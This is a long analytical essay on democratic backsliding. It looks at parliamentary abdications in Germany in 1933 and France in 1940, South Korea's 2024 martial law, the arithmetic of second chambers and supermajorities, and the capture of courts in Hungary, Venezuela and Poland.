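In *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, a legal history of the Enabling Act, Schneider (1953) counted 98 laws passed by the Reichstag in 1930, 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932. Emergency decrees rose from 42 in 1931 to 60 in 1932. Parliamentary lawmaking had nearly stopped under governments that were not trying to found a Nazi dictatorship, before Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933.

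Fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber on the night of 27 February, and Hitler blamed the Communists. The next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree under Article 48. It suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly and removed protections against arrest. It also let the national government take over the powers of any state government that failed to keep order. Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February, so once again nobody could vote to repeal the decree. After the election of 5 March a simple majority could have repealed it, but the Nazis and their nationalist allies held a majority, with 340 of the 647 seats.

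### The Enabling Act and the two-thirds rules

Hitler wanted more power than he could get through decrees, which needed Hindenburg's signature. His bill allowed the cabinet to pass laws for four years without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. German parliaments had delegated lawmaking before, in 1914 and during the hyperinflation of 1923, and Schneider found that the interior ministry started its draft from the 1923 text. The familiar form helped disguise how much more power this bill gave the cabinet. The earlier acts had allowed decrees, but this one allowed full laws and also covered the budget, borrowing and treaties.

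Because the bill changed the constitution, two thirds of all members (432 of 647) had to be present, and two thirds of those present had to vote for it. Absences could therefore defeat it, as well as votes against. The 81 Communists could not attend because they were in jail or in hiding. If all 120 Social Democrats had also stayed away, the remaining 446 members would still have been enough. If the 19 members of the Bavarian People's Party had joined them, attendance would have fallen to 427 and the Reichstag could not have passed the bill.

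Wilhelm Frick, the Nazi interior minister, saw the danger and proposed a change to the rules of procedure. Members who were absent without an excuse would count as present, and the Reichstag's president, Hermann Göring, would decide which excuses were valid. The official index of proceedings, Reichstagsprotokolle, records that the Reichstag adopted the change. Only the Social Democrats spoke against it. Schneider argues that the Reichstag departed from the constitution at this point, before it voted on the Enabling Act, because a rule of procedure cannot make absent members present.

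The bill passed on 23 March by 444 votes to 94. Göring then announced that 252 votes had been required, which the Nazis' 288 members could have supplied on their own. His calculation had two errors. He left out the Communists when he gave the membership as 566, and he took two thirds of that number and then two thirds of the result. The correct figure was 359, two thirds of the 538 members present.

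The vote also reached the correct figure. *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933*, a fact sheet from the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's modern parliament, notes that 444 votes would have been enough even with the Communists voting. It dates the cancellation of the Communists' seats to the Fire Decree, but Schneider finds no legal basis for the cancellation until a law of 31 March, which the cabinet made under the Enabling Act itself.

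The missing deputies still made a difference. With everyone present, the Catholic Centre Party could have defeated the bill by voting with the Social Democrats and Communists, because at most 373 votes would have remained in favour and 432 were needed. With the Communists and 26 Social Democrats missing, the bill would have passed even if the Centre had voted no, with 372 votes in favour and only 359 needed. The Centre now needed the Bavarian People's Party to vote no as well, and together they would have stopped the bill by six votes. The arrests had made it harder for any one party to save the constitution, so each could more easily believe that its own vote would achieve nothing.

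### What the Centre Party thought it was getting

Hitler and Frick negotiated with the Centre for several days. According to the Bundestag, they promised to preserve the Reichstag, the states, the rights of the churches and basic rights, and raised the possibility of a treaty with the Vatican. Schneider is more cautious about how precise these promises were. Cabinet minutes from 20 March record Hitler's claim that the Centre had accepted the need for the bill and asked only for a small committee to receive regular information about the government's measures.

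Brüning, a Centre deputy, later recalled that the party had also wanted a letter promising to restore the civil liberties suspended by the Fire Decree. Hitler and Frick agreed orally. When the letter did not arrive, they told the Centre's leader, Ludwig Kaas, that someone had already delivered it to the opera house where the Reichstag was meeting, but nobody had. Schneider accepts that such talks took place but thinks Brüning misremembered the timing, because the second and third readings of the bill together took about four minutes.

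Kaas told the Reichstag that the Centre agreed on the assumption that Hitler's assurances would guide the new laws. But the party's bargaining power came from its votes, which the government would no longer need once the Act passed, so the party could not punish a broken promise. Otto Wels, the Social Democratic leader, gave the plainest argument against the bill that day. He said the government already had a majority and could govern under the constitution, so it had a duty to do so.

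The upper chamber, the Reichsrat, met the same evening and raised no objection. Its delegates voted as their state governments instructed, and the Nazis controlled all of those governments by then. In Bavaria, Saxony and several other states, Hitler's government had installed commissioners under the Fire Decree. In Prussia, a presidential decree in February had overridden a court judgment that let the state's former ministers keep control of its votes. The use of emergency powers against the states had therefore ended the Reichsrat's independence a few weeks before the vote.

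By its own terms, the Act would lapse if another government replaced the present one, and it protected the Reichstag and Reichsrat as institutions. When the nationalist leader Alfred Hugenberg left the cabinet in June 1933, lawyers decided that the government had not changed so long as Hitler led it. In July the cabinet banned every party except the Nazis, which left the Reichstag in place but without an opposition. The cabinet abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934. The Act was extended three times and stayed in force until the Allies repealed it in September 1945.

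### The French vote of 10 July 1940

France's parliament gave up its powers after a military defeat. German troops had occupied more than half the country, and Marshal Philippe Pétain, a hero of the First World War, had become prime minister and signed an armistice. Henning explains in *La résistance légale des présidents de chambre* that to revise the 1875 constitution, each chamber first had to agree separately that revision was necessary, and then the two sat together as a National Assembly. Meeting in Vichy, both chambers agreed almost unanimously on 9 July. The next day, the Assembly gave the government all powers to issue a new constitution under Pétain's authority and signature.

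The vote was 569 to 80, with 20 declared abstentions. Here too, many members were missing. Parliament had expelled the Communists in January, after the Hitler-Stalin pact, and others were prisoners of war or had sailed for North Africa hoping to continue the fight. e-lyco's *80 parlementaires qui ont dit NON à Pétain* (2020) puts the yes votes at 63 per cent of the 907 members parliament had at the start of the year. A revision required an absolute majority of the Assembly's members, so the absences did not decide the result.

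Party control explains less in France than in Germany. The deputies who voted on 10 July belonged to a Chamber elected in 1936 with a majority for the left-wing Popular Front. The vote also did not neatly separate future collaborators from future resisters. The historian Richard Vinen, quoted in *The Eighty (Vichy France)*, points out that Joseph Laniel voted for Pétain and later helped to lead the Resistance, while Isidore Thivrier voted against and later sat on Vichy's National Council. In Vinen's view, the implications of supporting Pétain were not yet clear in July.

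### Why deputies vote themselves out of power

In *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff compared the two votes as collective abdications, in which a group surrenders its power and declares the surrender legitimate. He tested the usual explanations against what deputies said and wrote at the time. *Abdication and political collapse*, his shorter essay in Politika, covers the German half of the argument.

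Stormtroopers surrounded the opera house on 23 March and chanted threats. The Centre consented, while every Social Democrat who could attend voted no, even though the Social Democrats had more to fear. Coercion by itself therefore doesn't explain the Centre's consent. Ermakoff points out that some Social Democrats had considered abstaining to keep open the chance of a tolerable relationship with the regime, so they did not all believe they had nothing left to lose. The effect of a threat depends on how people interpret it, and people are surest of an interpretation when they think their colleagues share it.

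Hitler told a court in 1930 that his party would use legal means to gain power and then replace the system. In February 1933 Eugen Bolz, a Centre deputy, warned in a speech that the Nazis believed the state could do anything it liked. Kaas wrote of the danger of dictatorship in the Centre's bulletin, and a confidential memo discussed what had happened to the Catholic party in Fascist Italy. Miscalculation was nevertheless a popular excuse after the war. Oskar Farny, who had also been a Centre deputy, claimed that nobody in 1933 could have known where Hitler was heading. Ermakoff concludes that much of the misjudgement came after the decision, as deputies looked for reasons to think they had chosen well.

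Some historians instead suspect the Centre of sympathy with authoritarian government. Ermakoff answers that willing accomplices would not have agonised as these deputies did. In their private meeting on 23 March, Brüning called the bill the most monstrous demand ever made of a parliament, and Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and the former chancellor Joseph Wirth said they opposed it. But in the chamber, every Centre member present, including Brüning, voted for it.

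Ermakoff's own explanation is that most deputies were undecided and waited to see what their colleagues would do, because nobody wanted to stand alone. Kaas told the meeting that no one could bear responsibility for an isolated vote and that "the vote needs to be depersonalized". According to Ermakoff, a group can converge when members follow colleagues who have already committed themselves, or when they predict the group's decision from private conversations and public events that everyone knows about.

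An example based on Mark Granovetter's model of crowds shows how fragile the first process is. Suppose ten deputies all want to vote no, but each waits for a certain number of colleagues to commit first. One needs nobody, another needs one colleague, another needs two, and so on up to nine. Once the boldest commits, the others follow one by one, and all ten vote no. Now suppose the deputy who needed one colleague needs two instead. The boldest commits, nobody joins, and the other nine vote yes. A little more caution in one deputy has cut the votes against from ten to one, although all ten still want to vote no.

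This account explains why a party's deputies vote together better than it explains how they vote. The Social Democrats also looked to one another when deciding what to do. In a recollection included in SPD Stuttgart's *Otto Wels*, the deputy Josef Felder describes a debate that lasted into the morning of the vote. Some members wanted to send Göring a sharp protest and leave Berlin, but Wels and Kurt Schumacher argued for attending, and the group went in together. The party had survived Bismarck's ban on socialist organisations, which Wels recalled in his speech, and it had no prospect of a deal on schools or churches. An observer would need facts like these to predict how each party would vote.

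Coercion also has a role in Ermakoff's argument. Violence made it more dangerous to dissent alone, which gave deputies more reason to wait for one another, and the arrests had already removed many of those most certain to vote no. Intimidation plausibly mattered mainly because it discouraged the first few dissenters. The same mechanism can also end dictatorships. One of Ermakoff's cases is the Spanish Cortes, a parliament Franco created, which voted in November 1976 for the reform that led to democracy.

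### South Korea, 3 December 2024

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law in war or a comparable national emergency. He must notify the National Assembly without delay, and if a majority of all its members (151 of 300) asks him to lift martial law, he must comply. Unlike Hindenburg, he cannot dissolve the Assembly.

President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, faced an Assembly in which his opponents held 192 seats. They had impeached several of his officials and cut his budget. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, he announced martial law on television, saying he had to root out "anti-state forces".

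The law required a cabinet meeting first, but this check failed. According to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*, Yoon told six cabinet members about his plan and later summoned six more to make up a quorum. He opened the meeting as soon as four of those six had arrived, and never notified the other seven members.

A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and police closed the gates. Some members got in on foot before police fully sealed the grounds, and others climbed the fence, among them the 67-year-old Speaker, Woo Won-shik. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, broadcast his climb live and urged the public to come. Crowds gathered outside and obstructed military vehicles. Special forces landed by helicopter and broke windows to enter the main building, while parliamentary staff piled furniture in the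 corridors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers.

At about one in the morning, the members inside voted to lift martial law. News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law* reports that 190 of the 300 members voted in favor and none against. Eighteen of the 190 belonged to Yoon's party. The soldiers began to withdraw, but Yoon took about three more hours to announce that he would comply.

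The troops could probably have prevented the vote by using all the force available to them. Senior officers later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag members out of the chamber, which he denied. The special forces did not fight their way in. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. This was closer to hesitation than to mutiny, since soldiers had obeyed the order to go to the Assembly but, in front of cameras and a crowd, held back from the violence needed to empty it.

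### From impeachment to the appeal court

Impeachment needed two thirds of all members, or 200 votes, so the opposition could not impeach Yoon alone. The first attempt, on 7 December, failed because nearly all of Yoon's party walked out and only 195 members voted. This fits Ermakoff's argument. Although the ballot was secret, the walkout meant that anyone who stayed was visibly breaking ranks. A week later the party still opposed impeachment but let its members take part. The motion passed with 204 votes, at least 12 of which must have come from Yoon's party.

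The Constitutional Court removed Yoon unanimously on 4 April 2025. It found that the required kind of emergency had not existed, that he had not held a proper cabinet meeting, and that he had sent soldiers to stop the Assembly from using its power to end martial law. A president who disliked the opposition's conduct could have taken his case to the voters. The judges credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police. Lee won the presidential election in June.

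A criminal court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment on 19 February 2026 for leading an insurrection. *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection* (Koo) reports that prosecutors accused him of ordering the arrest of the Speaker and the leaders of both main parties. Yoon argued that he had used a lawful presidential power against an opposition that was paralysing the government. The judges treated this as a motive, not a defence. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026), they held that martial law cannot lawfully infringe the Assembly's authority, and that "the core of this case lies in sending the military to the National Assembly". Yoon's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, received 30 years.

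Yoon has appealed his life sentence. UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* reports that the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027 and that prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. A separate seven-year sentence, for offences that include using the presidential security service to block his arrest, became final in July 2026. He is also appealing a 30-year sentence over drone flights towards Pyongyang in October 2024. On 26 November, the Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal on a perjury charge, as The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026) reports.

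The same court also ruled on when an official becomes part of an unlawful emergency. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) describes the court's 19 November judgment on Han Duck-soo, the former prime minister. The judges ruled that Han joined the insurrection after the declaration, when he pressed ministers to sign the decree and discussed blockading the Assembly. They did not find him guilty for his earlier role in arranging the cabinet meeting, and sent his 15-year sentence back to the lower court.

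### Why Seoul's parliament held

| | Germany, March 1933 | France, July 1940 | South Korea, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the legislature | Government parties, short of two thirds | Chamber elected with a left-wing majority | Opposition parties, 192 of 300 seats |
| Votes required | Two thirds of those present, to give power away | Absolute majority of members, to give power away | 151 of 300, to take power back |
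| Could members meet? | Yes, except those in jail, in hiding or in exile | Yes, with many absent | Yes, after getting past police and troops |
| Armed force | Stormtroopers supported the government | The army had lost the war; German troops occupied much of the country | Soldiers entered but did not clear the chamber |

Even a three-quarters requirement would not have stopped Germany's Enabling Act, which won 83 per cent of the votes cast, or Pétain's law in France, which won 88 per cent. In Seoul, if lifting martial law had required two thirds of all members, the 190 who reached the chamber would have been ten short. A supermajority requirement protects a parliament when the government needs its consent, but also makes it harder for the parliament to act against the government.

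The Korean members also had an easier choice. Most were voting against a president from a rival party who had sent soldiers into the parliament building, and those inside could see that other members had come too. They had about two and a half hours, whereas German and French deputies had days to negotiate, collect assurances and find reasons to give way. The Korean leaders had also committed themselves publicly before most members arrived.

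The margin was still narrow. If police had kept another 40 members outside, the vote would have fallen one short. Party control mattered too, since about 90 per cent of opposition members took part but only a sixth of the members from Yoon's party did. If his party had held 160 of the 300 seats and turnout rates had stayed the same, about 152 members would have voted. But a president whose party held that many seats would have had less reason to declare martial law.

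## Second chambers and rules for changing the constitution

Yoon sent soldiers to the Assembly because he could not win a vote there. Even a government that wins every vote in its main chamber may have to win over a second chamber, and it usually needs more than a simple majority to change the constitution. About 80 countries have a second chamber, according to International IDEA's *Bicameralism primer*, and second chambers are more common in large, federal or presidential countries.

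### The arithmetic of two chambers

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Bicameral Legislature*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, asked how few voters a group needs to control a legislature. If 49 voters are divided into seven districts of seven, four votes win a district and four districts win the chamber, so 16 voters in the right places are enough. That is 33 per cent of the electorate, and the share falls towards 25 per cent (half the voters in half the districts) as the number of districts and the number of voters in each grow. With 199 districts of 199 voters each, 10,000 of the 39,601 voters can control the chamber. They need not agree about much, because the representatives of voters who want a dam can trade votes with the representatives of voters who want a road.

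If the 49 voters are arranged in a square, with the columns electing one chamber and the rows electing the other, a block of 16 voters, four rows by four columns, could still control both. Buchanan and Tullock argue that nobody could hold such a block together. If one member leaves, the organisers must find two replacements, one to restore the majority in the row and one in the column, so every member can demand nearly double the usual favours. The organisers do just as well to build each majority separately and let the two overlap by chance. Grofman, Brunell and Feld (2012), in *Towards a theory of bicameralism*, write the result as 1/4 + 1/4 − (1/4 × 1/4) = 7/16, or about 44 per cent of voters. The last term avoids double-counting voters who belong to both majorities.

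A single chamber would need a seven-eighths majority rule to require that much support. Such a rule would also block many measures that most people want, whereas two chambers pass those almost as easily as one. If everybody cares equally about a question, a national majority will usually win most districts, however they are drawn. In this model, a second chamber therefore obstructs a well-organised minority that trades favours but barely slows a majority faction, which Madison found the harder case.

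Two chambers also make existing laws harder to replace. Hammond and Miller (1987) showed in *The Core of the Constitution* that dividing a legislature tends to create policies that no proposal can defeat. Suppose the three members of one chamber want tax rates of 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and those of the other want 40, 50 and 60. If the current rate is 45, a cut to 40 fails in the second chamber and a rise to 50 fails in the first. No proposal can defeat any rate between 30 and 50, the positions of the two middle members. With only the first chamber, members would move the rate to 30. An executive veto adds to this stability, and the legislature's power to override the veto reduces it.

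Requiring both chambers to agree protects the public only until a faction has changed the law. If the faction raises the rate to 45 while it holds both chambers and then loses one, it can still use the other to block its opponents from lowering the rate.

### When a second chamber adds nothing, or protects a minority

Madison wrote in *The Federalist 62* that "sinister combinations" become less likely "in proportion to the dissimilarity in the genius of the two bodies". Grofman and colleagues point out that the dissimilarity he had in mind went beyond districts, since senators would also serve longer terms and state legislatures would choose them. If the same voters elect both chambers from the same districts, the second mostly repeats the first. Different districts don't help much when a national swing gives both chambers to one party, as in the 2026 midterms. A chamber that can only delay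 bills is a weak check even when the opposition controls it.

Unequal representation makes the chambers different but gives some voters more power than others. The 26 least populous American states have about 18 per cent of the population and elect a majority of the Senate, so in principle about 9 per cent of the country's voters, if spread across those states in the right way, could choose that majority. No real faction is close to doing so, since these states include politically opposed ones such as Vermont and Wyoming. But a minority that controls an unequal chamber can block laws and appointments, as well as any attempt to make the chamber more equal. Buchanan and Tullock note that this unfairness could be avoided by giving one region extra seats in one chamber and another region extra seats in the other.

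Some rulers have added second chambers for their own protection. *A Two-Headed Creature*, a study of African autocracies, finds that a second chamber becomes more likely as the opposition grows stronger, though it describes the statistical evidence for this as only suggestive. A second chamber can stop bills from a lower chamber that the ruler no longer fully controls, and it provides seats for loyalists who lost theirs. In federal systems, *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* argues, state governments can restrain an aspiring autocrat only if they have substantial control over matters such as policing, courts and elections, and it is also crucial who governs them.

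### Hungary, 2010–2011

The same arithmetic applies to supermajorities. A party can win two thirds of equal districts with only a third of all votes if it takes half the vote in each district it wins. Hungary had one chamber, but if two chambers with different districts both require two thirds, the formula of Grofman and colleagues puts the share of votes needed at 2/3 − (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

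In 1989 Hungary's Communists and the democratic opposition rewrote the constitution of 1949 and deliberately left it easy to replace. Two thirds of all members of parliament, 258 of 386, could amend it or adopt a new one without a referendum or a second vote by a later parliament. Jakab and Sonnevend explain in *Continuity with Deficiencies* (2013) that the negotiators expected the first freely elected parliament to write a permanent constitution. By the autumn of 1990 the parties were too divided to agree on one, so the temporary rule stayed in force for twenty years.

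The election law made a two-thirds majority much easier to win. It combined 176 single-member districts with party lists and gave the largest party extra seats to help it form a stable government. In April 2010 the conservative party Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53 per cent of the vote and 263 seats, five more than they needed to rewrite the constitution. A strictly proportional system would have given them about 203.

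An earlier coalition, which also held two thirds of the seats between 1994 and 1998, had set a higher barrier by adding a clause that required four fifths of members to approve the procedure for preparing a new constitution. Fidesz would have needed 309 votes, including 46 from other parties. On 5 July 2010 it repealed the clause with its own two thirds. *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation* (Kovács and Tóth, 2011) reports the political theorist Andrew Arato's objection that two thirds cannot change what only four fifths can change. His objection fits the clause's purpose, but the clause did not require four fifths to approve its own repeal.

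The rules required public consultation only for government bills, so individual members avoided it by introducing many of the most important measures as private bills. Parliament also let a two-thirds vote cut off debate on any subject, according to Scheppele's 2013 testimony to a US commission, *Hungary is on the Verge of Tyranny*. Some constitutional amendments took only a few weeks from proposal to adoption. More detailed procedures might not have helped. International IDEA's *Parliamentary rules democratic backsliding and resilient design* warns that no set of rules can cover every abuse and that too many rules create new ways to manipulate parliament.

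The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) counted 12 amendments to the old constitution between May 2010 and January 2012. One let the prime minister appoint the head of a powerful new media authority to a nine-year term. Another extended the chief prosecutor's term from six years to nine and required a two-thirds vote of parliament to elect a successor. If a later parliament could not reach that majority, the existing prosecutor would remain in office.

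Members of the governing parties introduced the new constitution on 14 March 2011, and parliament passed it on 18 April. D&T's *New constitution passed* (2011) gives the vote as 262 to 44, with one abstention. The Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted the vote, but the governing parties had enough members to pass the text without them. In the Reichstag, a boycott might have defeated it. The president, whom Fidesz had chosen, signed the constitution a week later.

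Fidesz then used the two-thirds rule to bind its successors. The new constitution refers more than 50 times to "cardinal laws", which parliament can adopt or amend only with two thirds of the members present. They cover the courts and the police, but also family policy and the basic rules on taxes and pensions. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, accepted in its *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011) that some subjects deserve this protection and that other countries have such laws. It warned that elections matter less as more policy moves beyond the reach of a simple majority. A new government with 60 per cent of the seats could still be unable to change the basic rules on pensions. Removing this obstacle took another disproportionate result. In April 2026 the opposition party Tisza won 53 per cent of the vote and 138 of 199 seats,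 with nearly all votes counted, according to OSW's *Elections in Hungary*.

The government claimed a mandate for major change, although Fidesz had not told voters before the 2010 election that it would replace the constitution. Scholars disagreed about how dangerous the new constitution was. Scheppele argued in March 2013 that Hungary was close to meeting Madison's definition of tyranny, all powers in the same hands. Jakab and Sonnevend criticised several provisions but found that most of the content came from the 1989 constitution and that the text gave no grounds for talk of an "emerging dictatorship". They finished their article in September 2012, before an amendment barred the Constitutional Court from judging whether future amendments conflicted with constitutional principles. Their point about the text is fair, but it matters more for the question of capture that one party could change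 the text whenever it wished and choose many of the officials who applied it.

### Venezuela, 1999

Fidesz met the threshold for changing Hungary's constitution. Venezuela's 1961 constitution allowed changes only if both chambers of Congress approved them and then either the voters or a majority of the state legislatures did too. Hugo Chávez, who won the presidency in December 1998, could not have met this requirement because his supporters were a minority in Congress. He instead proposed electing a constituent assembly, which the constitution did not mention.

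ConstitutionNet's *Constitutional history* describes the legal question as whether popular sovereignty could justify such an assembly without an amendment to create it. In two decisions on 19 January 1999, the Supreme Court held that the president could consult voters on the idea in a referendum, but did not say whether the constitution had to be amended first. Chávez ordered the referendum on his first day in office. In later rulings, the court found parts of his decree unconstitutional and held that the assembly would remain bound by the 1961 constitution. In April, 82 per cent of those voting approved the assembly, though fewer than four in ten eligible voters took part.

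Brewer-Carías explains in *The 1999 Venezuelan Constitution-Making Process as an Instrument for Framing the Development* how the electoral system magnified Chávez's majority. Voters chose 104 of the 131 members in regional districts, where each voter had as many votes as there were seats. If 60 per cent of voters in a district backed every name on one list, that list won every seat. Another 24 members came from a single national district in which each voter had ten votes. Chávez endorsed 20 candidates there, giving his supporters in the east one list of ten and those in the west another, and all 20 won. His candidates took 66 per cent of the vote and 94 per cent of the seats, 123 in total. A proportional system would have given them about 86 seats.

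Brewer-Carías was one of the assembly's few opposition members, and his description of what followed as a coup is partisan, but the main events are not in doubt. In August the assembly declared that it had original power to limit or abolish any public body. It set up a commission to intervene in the courts, and displaced Congress and the state legislatures, which voters had elected only months earlier. The Supreme Court upheld these acts on 14 October, contradicting its earlier ruling that the assembly was bound by the constitution. About two months later the assembly replaced almost all the judges.

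Voters approved the new constitution in December by 72 per cent to 28, on a turnout of about 44 per cent. It created a single-chamber National Assembly, which abolished the Senate. Five days later the constituent assembly adopted a transitional regime without putting it to the voters. The constituent assembly itself appointed the new supreme court, the electoral council, the prosecutor general and an interim legislature.

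Chávez's supporters had a serious argument for avoiding Congress. The two traditional parties had won 93 per cent of the vote in 1988 but only 36 per cent in November 1998, and under the amendment rules these politicians could have blocked reform even as voters were abandoning them. Brewer-Carías himself blames those parties for refusing to change. But once the court had given up trying, nobody could hold the assembly to its task of drafting a constitution. The rules in Chávez's own constitution later constrained him more. In December 2007 voters rejected a set of amendments that the National Assembly had passed. In February 2009 he put the proposal to end presidential term limits to voters again, and they approved it.

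### Poland's Senate, 2019–2023

Poland shows what a weak second chamber can do when the opposition controls it. The Sejm, the lower chamber, has 460 members and can dismiss the government. The 100 senators have 30 days to accept, amend or reject a bill, or 14 days if the government has declared it urgent. The Polish Senate's *How an act is made?* (2026) explains that the Sejm can then overrule them by an absolute majority, meaning more votes in favour than votes against and abstentions combined. The Senate must consent to constitutional amendments and to the appointment of the ombudsman, who defends citizens' rights against the state, but the Sejm alone chooses the constitutional judges.

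In *The Future of Poland's Second Chamber* (2018), Granat found little evidence that the Senate was an effective check. Voters elect both chambers on the same day, and in both 2011 and 2015 the party that won the Sejm also won the Senate. Between 2001 and 2005, the Senate rejected six of 899 bills, and the Sejm accepted only one of those rejections. The Senate amended about half of the bills, but mostly on minor points of drafting.

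In Poland's October 2019 election, the opposition parties mostly avoided competing with one another for Senate seats. The governing Law and Justice party won only 48, which gave its opponents a majority of one or two when they voted together. Law and Justice kept 235 seats in the Sejm, the lower house, four more than it needed to overrule the Senate if everyone voted. *Poland's Parliament is now divided* predicted that the Senate's power to delay bills for 30 days would still limit the party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, who was used to controlling both chambers.

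The delay mattered most in the spring of 2020, when the government wanted to hold the presidential election of 10 May entirely by post because of the pandemic. The Sejm passed the bill on 6 April. The senators used nearly all of their 30 days and rejected it on 5 May. The Sejm overruled them on 7 May, but three days was too little time to organise a postal vote. The election took place on 28 June under a different law, with polling stations open. A small party within the governing coalition also opposed voting in May, which helped the senators.

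Senators had more influence where the Sejm needed their agreement. In 2021 they rejected three of the Sejm's choices for ombudsman before both chambers accepted Marcin Wiącek, a law professor supported by government and opposition. They never had to use their veto over constitutional amendments, since Law and Justice was more than 70 votes short of the two thirds it needed in the Sejm. The party could still change the courts through ordinary statutes, which the senators could only delay. A hostile president would have been a stronger obstacle, because overriding a presidential veto takes three fifths of the Sejm, but Andrzej Duda had been the party's own candidate.

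Law and Justice fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to amend Poland's constitution partly because it was less popular than Fidesz had been in Hungary. It won 38 per cent of the vote in 2015 and 51 per cent of the seats in the Sejm, a bonus of about 13 percentage points, compared with 15 for Fidesz in 2010. With Fidesz's 53 per cent of the vote and a similar bonus, it would have had close to two thirds of the seats.

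### Do second chambers help democracies survive?

The cross-national evidence is thin. Grofman and colleagues, whose own data come from the US Congress, wrote that Buchanan and Tullock's theory had led to almost no empirical work in nearly fifty years. *Second parliamentary chambers as safeguards against democratic backsliding* (2022) addresses the question directly but compares only the Czech and Polish senates. Larger comparisons would be hard to interpret. Second chambers are more common in federal countries, which have other checks, and some autocrats create them because their opponents are gaining strength.

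A democracy can do without a second chamber. Denmark, Sweden and Norway, at the top of V-Dem's democracy ranking, all have a single chamber. Each requires a general election between the first step of a constitutional change and its final approval, and Denmark also holds a referendum in which at least 40 per cent of eligible voters must vote yes. A similar election requirement in Hungary would have made Fidesz wait until after the 2014 election to adopt its constitution. The requirement might only have delayed the party, which won two thirds of the seats again that year under election rules it had rewritten.

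## Independent courts

A rule requiring an intervening election or a two-thirds vote protects nobody if a government can ignore it. In most democracies, judges decide whether the government has broken such rules. They can void a law, reinstate an official, and punish people who have tried to seize power, as courts in South Korea and Brazil have done.

### From lawsuit to obedience

Judges can usually rule on a law or an official act only after someone with the right to sue challenges it. They then decide whether the constitution or a statute permits it, and the losing side has to obey. In *The Federalist 78*, Alexander Hamilton wrote that the courts control neither the army nor the treasury and have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment".

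A government can attack this process by choosing the judges. Suppose 15 judges serve nine-year terms that end at different times, and the majority in parliament fills every vacancy. A party that governs for four years will fill six or seven seats, just short of a majority, but after eight years it will have filled about 13. Long, staggered terms therefore delay a faction's control of the court, but don't prevent it if the faction keeps winning elections. Having several bodies choose the judges helps, provided one party does not control all of those bodies.

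A government can also limit the cases that judges may hear. In October 2010 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on severance pay. Within weeks, Fidesz amended the constitution to remove most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws. In 1868 the US Congress abolished a type of appeal while the Supreme Court was considering one from a newspaper editor in military custody. The justices accepted the change and dismissed his case.

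Finally, a government can disobey a court's rulings. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg has argued that parties tolerate independent courts as insurance against losing power. Suppose a court does the governing party 10 units of harm a year by blocking its policies, but would prevent 30 units of harm a year in opposition by protecting it from its rivals. The party gains from having the court if the party's chance of losing office is above one in four. A party that expects to stay in power has less reason to obey, especially if controlling the court would help it win. DRG Links' *Judicial Backsliding* (2024) summarises related research, which predicts that courts will defer more to an executive with strong party support in the legislature.

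### Poland: the fight over five seats

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal has 15 judges, whom the Sejm elects for nine years. In 2015 the governing party, Civic Platform, expected to lose the October election. European Pravda's *How political infighting paralysed Poland's constitutional court* (2026) reports that the party changed the law so that the outgoing Sejm could choose successors to judges whose terms would end after the vote. The Sejm filled five seats on 8 October. Three of those seats became vacant in early November, before the new Sejm met, and the other two in December.

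President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of the five judges chosen by the old Sejm, which Civic Platform had led. After Law and Justice won the election, it declared all five choices void and elected five judges of its own on 2 December. Duda swore in four of them that night. The next day the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had lawfully filled the three seats that opened in November but had no right to fill the two that opened in December. Law and Justice was therefore entitled to fill only two of the five seats.

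The chief justice, Andrzej Rzepliński, barred the three judges elected to occupied seats from hearing cases, which left 12 judges at work. The Sejm then passed a law requiring at least 13 judges in the most important cases, so the Tribunal could not hear them without admitting one of the disputed judges. The law also required a two-thirds majority to strike down a statute, raising the minimum from five votes on a nine-judge panel to nine votes. Judges also had to hear cases in order of arrival, which would have delayed any challenge to new legislation.

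In March 2016 the 12 judges set the law aside, relied directly on the constitution, and ruled the law invalid. A ruling must be published in the official journal to take effect, and the government refused to publish this one, arguing that 12 judges had no power to decide the case. Law and Justice also had a fair complaint about the court's balance, since Civic Platform's five choices would have left 14 of the 15 seats with judges elected while Civic Platform governed. But the remedy was to fill vacancies as they arose.

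Rzepliński's term ended in December 2016. Under a new law, Duda appointed Julia Przyłębska, one of the judges Law and Justice had chosen, as acting head. She admitted the three disputed judges and soon became chief justice. Ordinary retirements gave the party's appointees a majority the following year. *Designed to Fail* (Krzyżanowska and Schultz, 2025) emphasises that all this happened without a constitutional amendment, and describes the result as a rubber-stamp body subordinate to the ruling majority.

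A government can also use a court it has subdued to make changes that parliament has not passed. In October 2020 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal banned abortion in cases of severe foetal defects, the ground for nearly all legal abortions in the country. The Sejm had considered such a ban for years without passing one. The European Center for Populism Studies calls the ban the Tribunal's signature achievement. Meanwhile, the Tribunal's judgments fell from about 70 a year to about 20, according to Chifu in *Polonia. Situația la zi în războiul politic pentru Curtea Constituțională*.

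### What European courts could do

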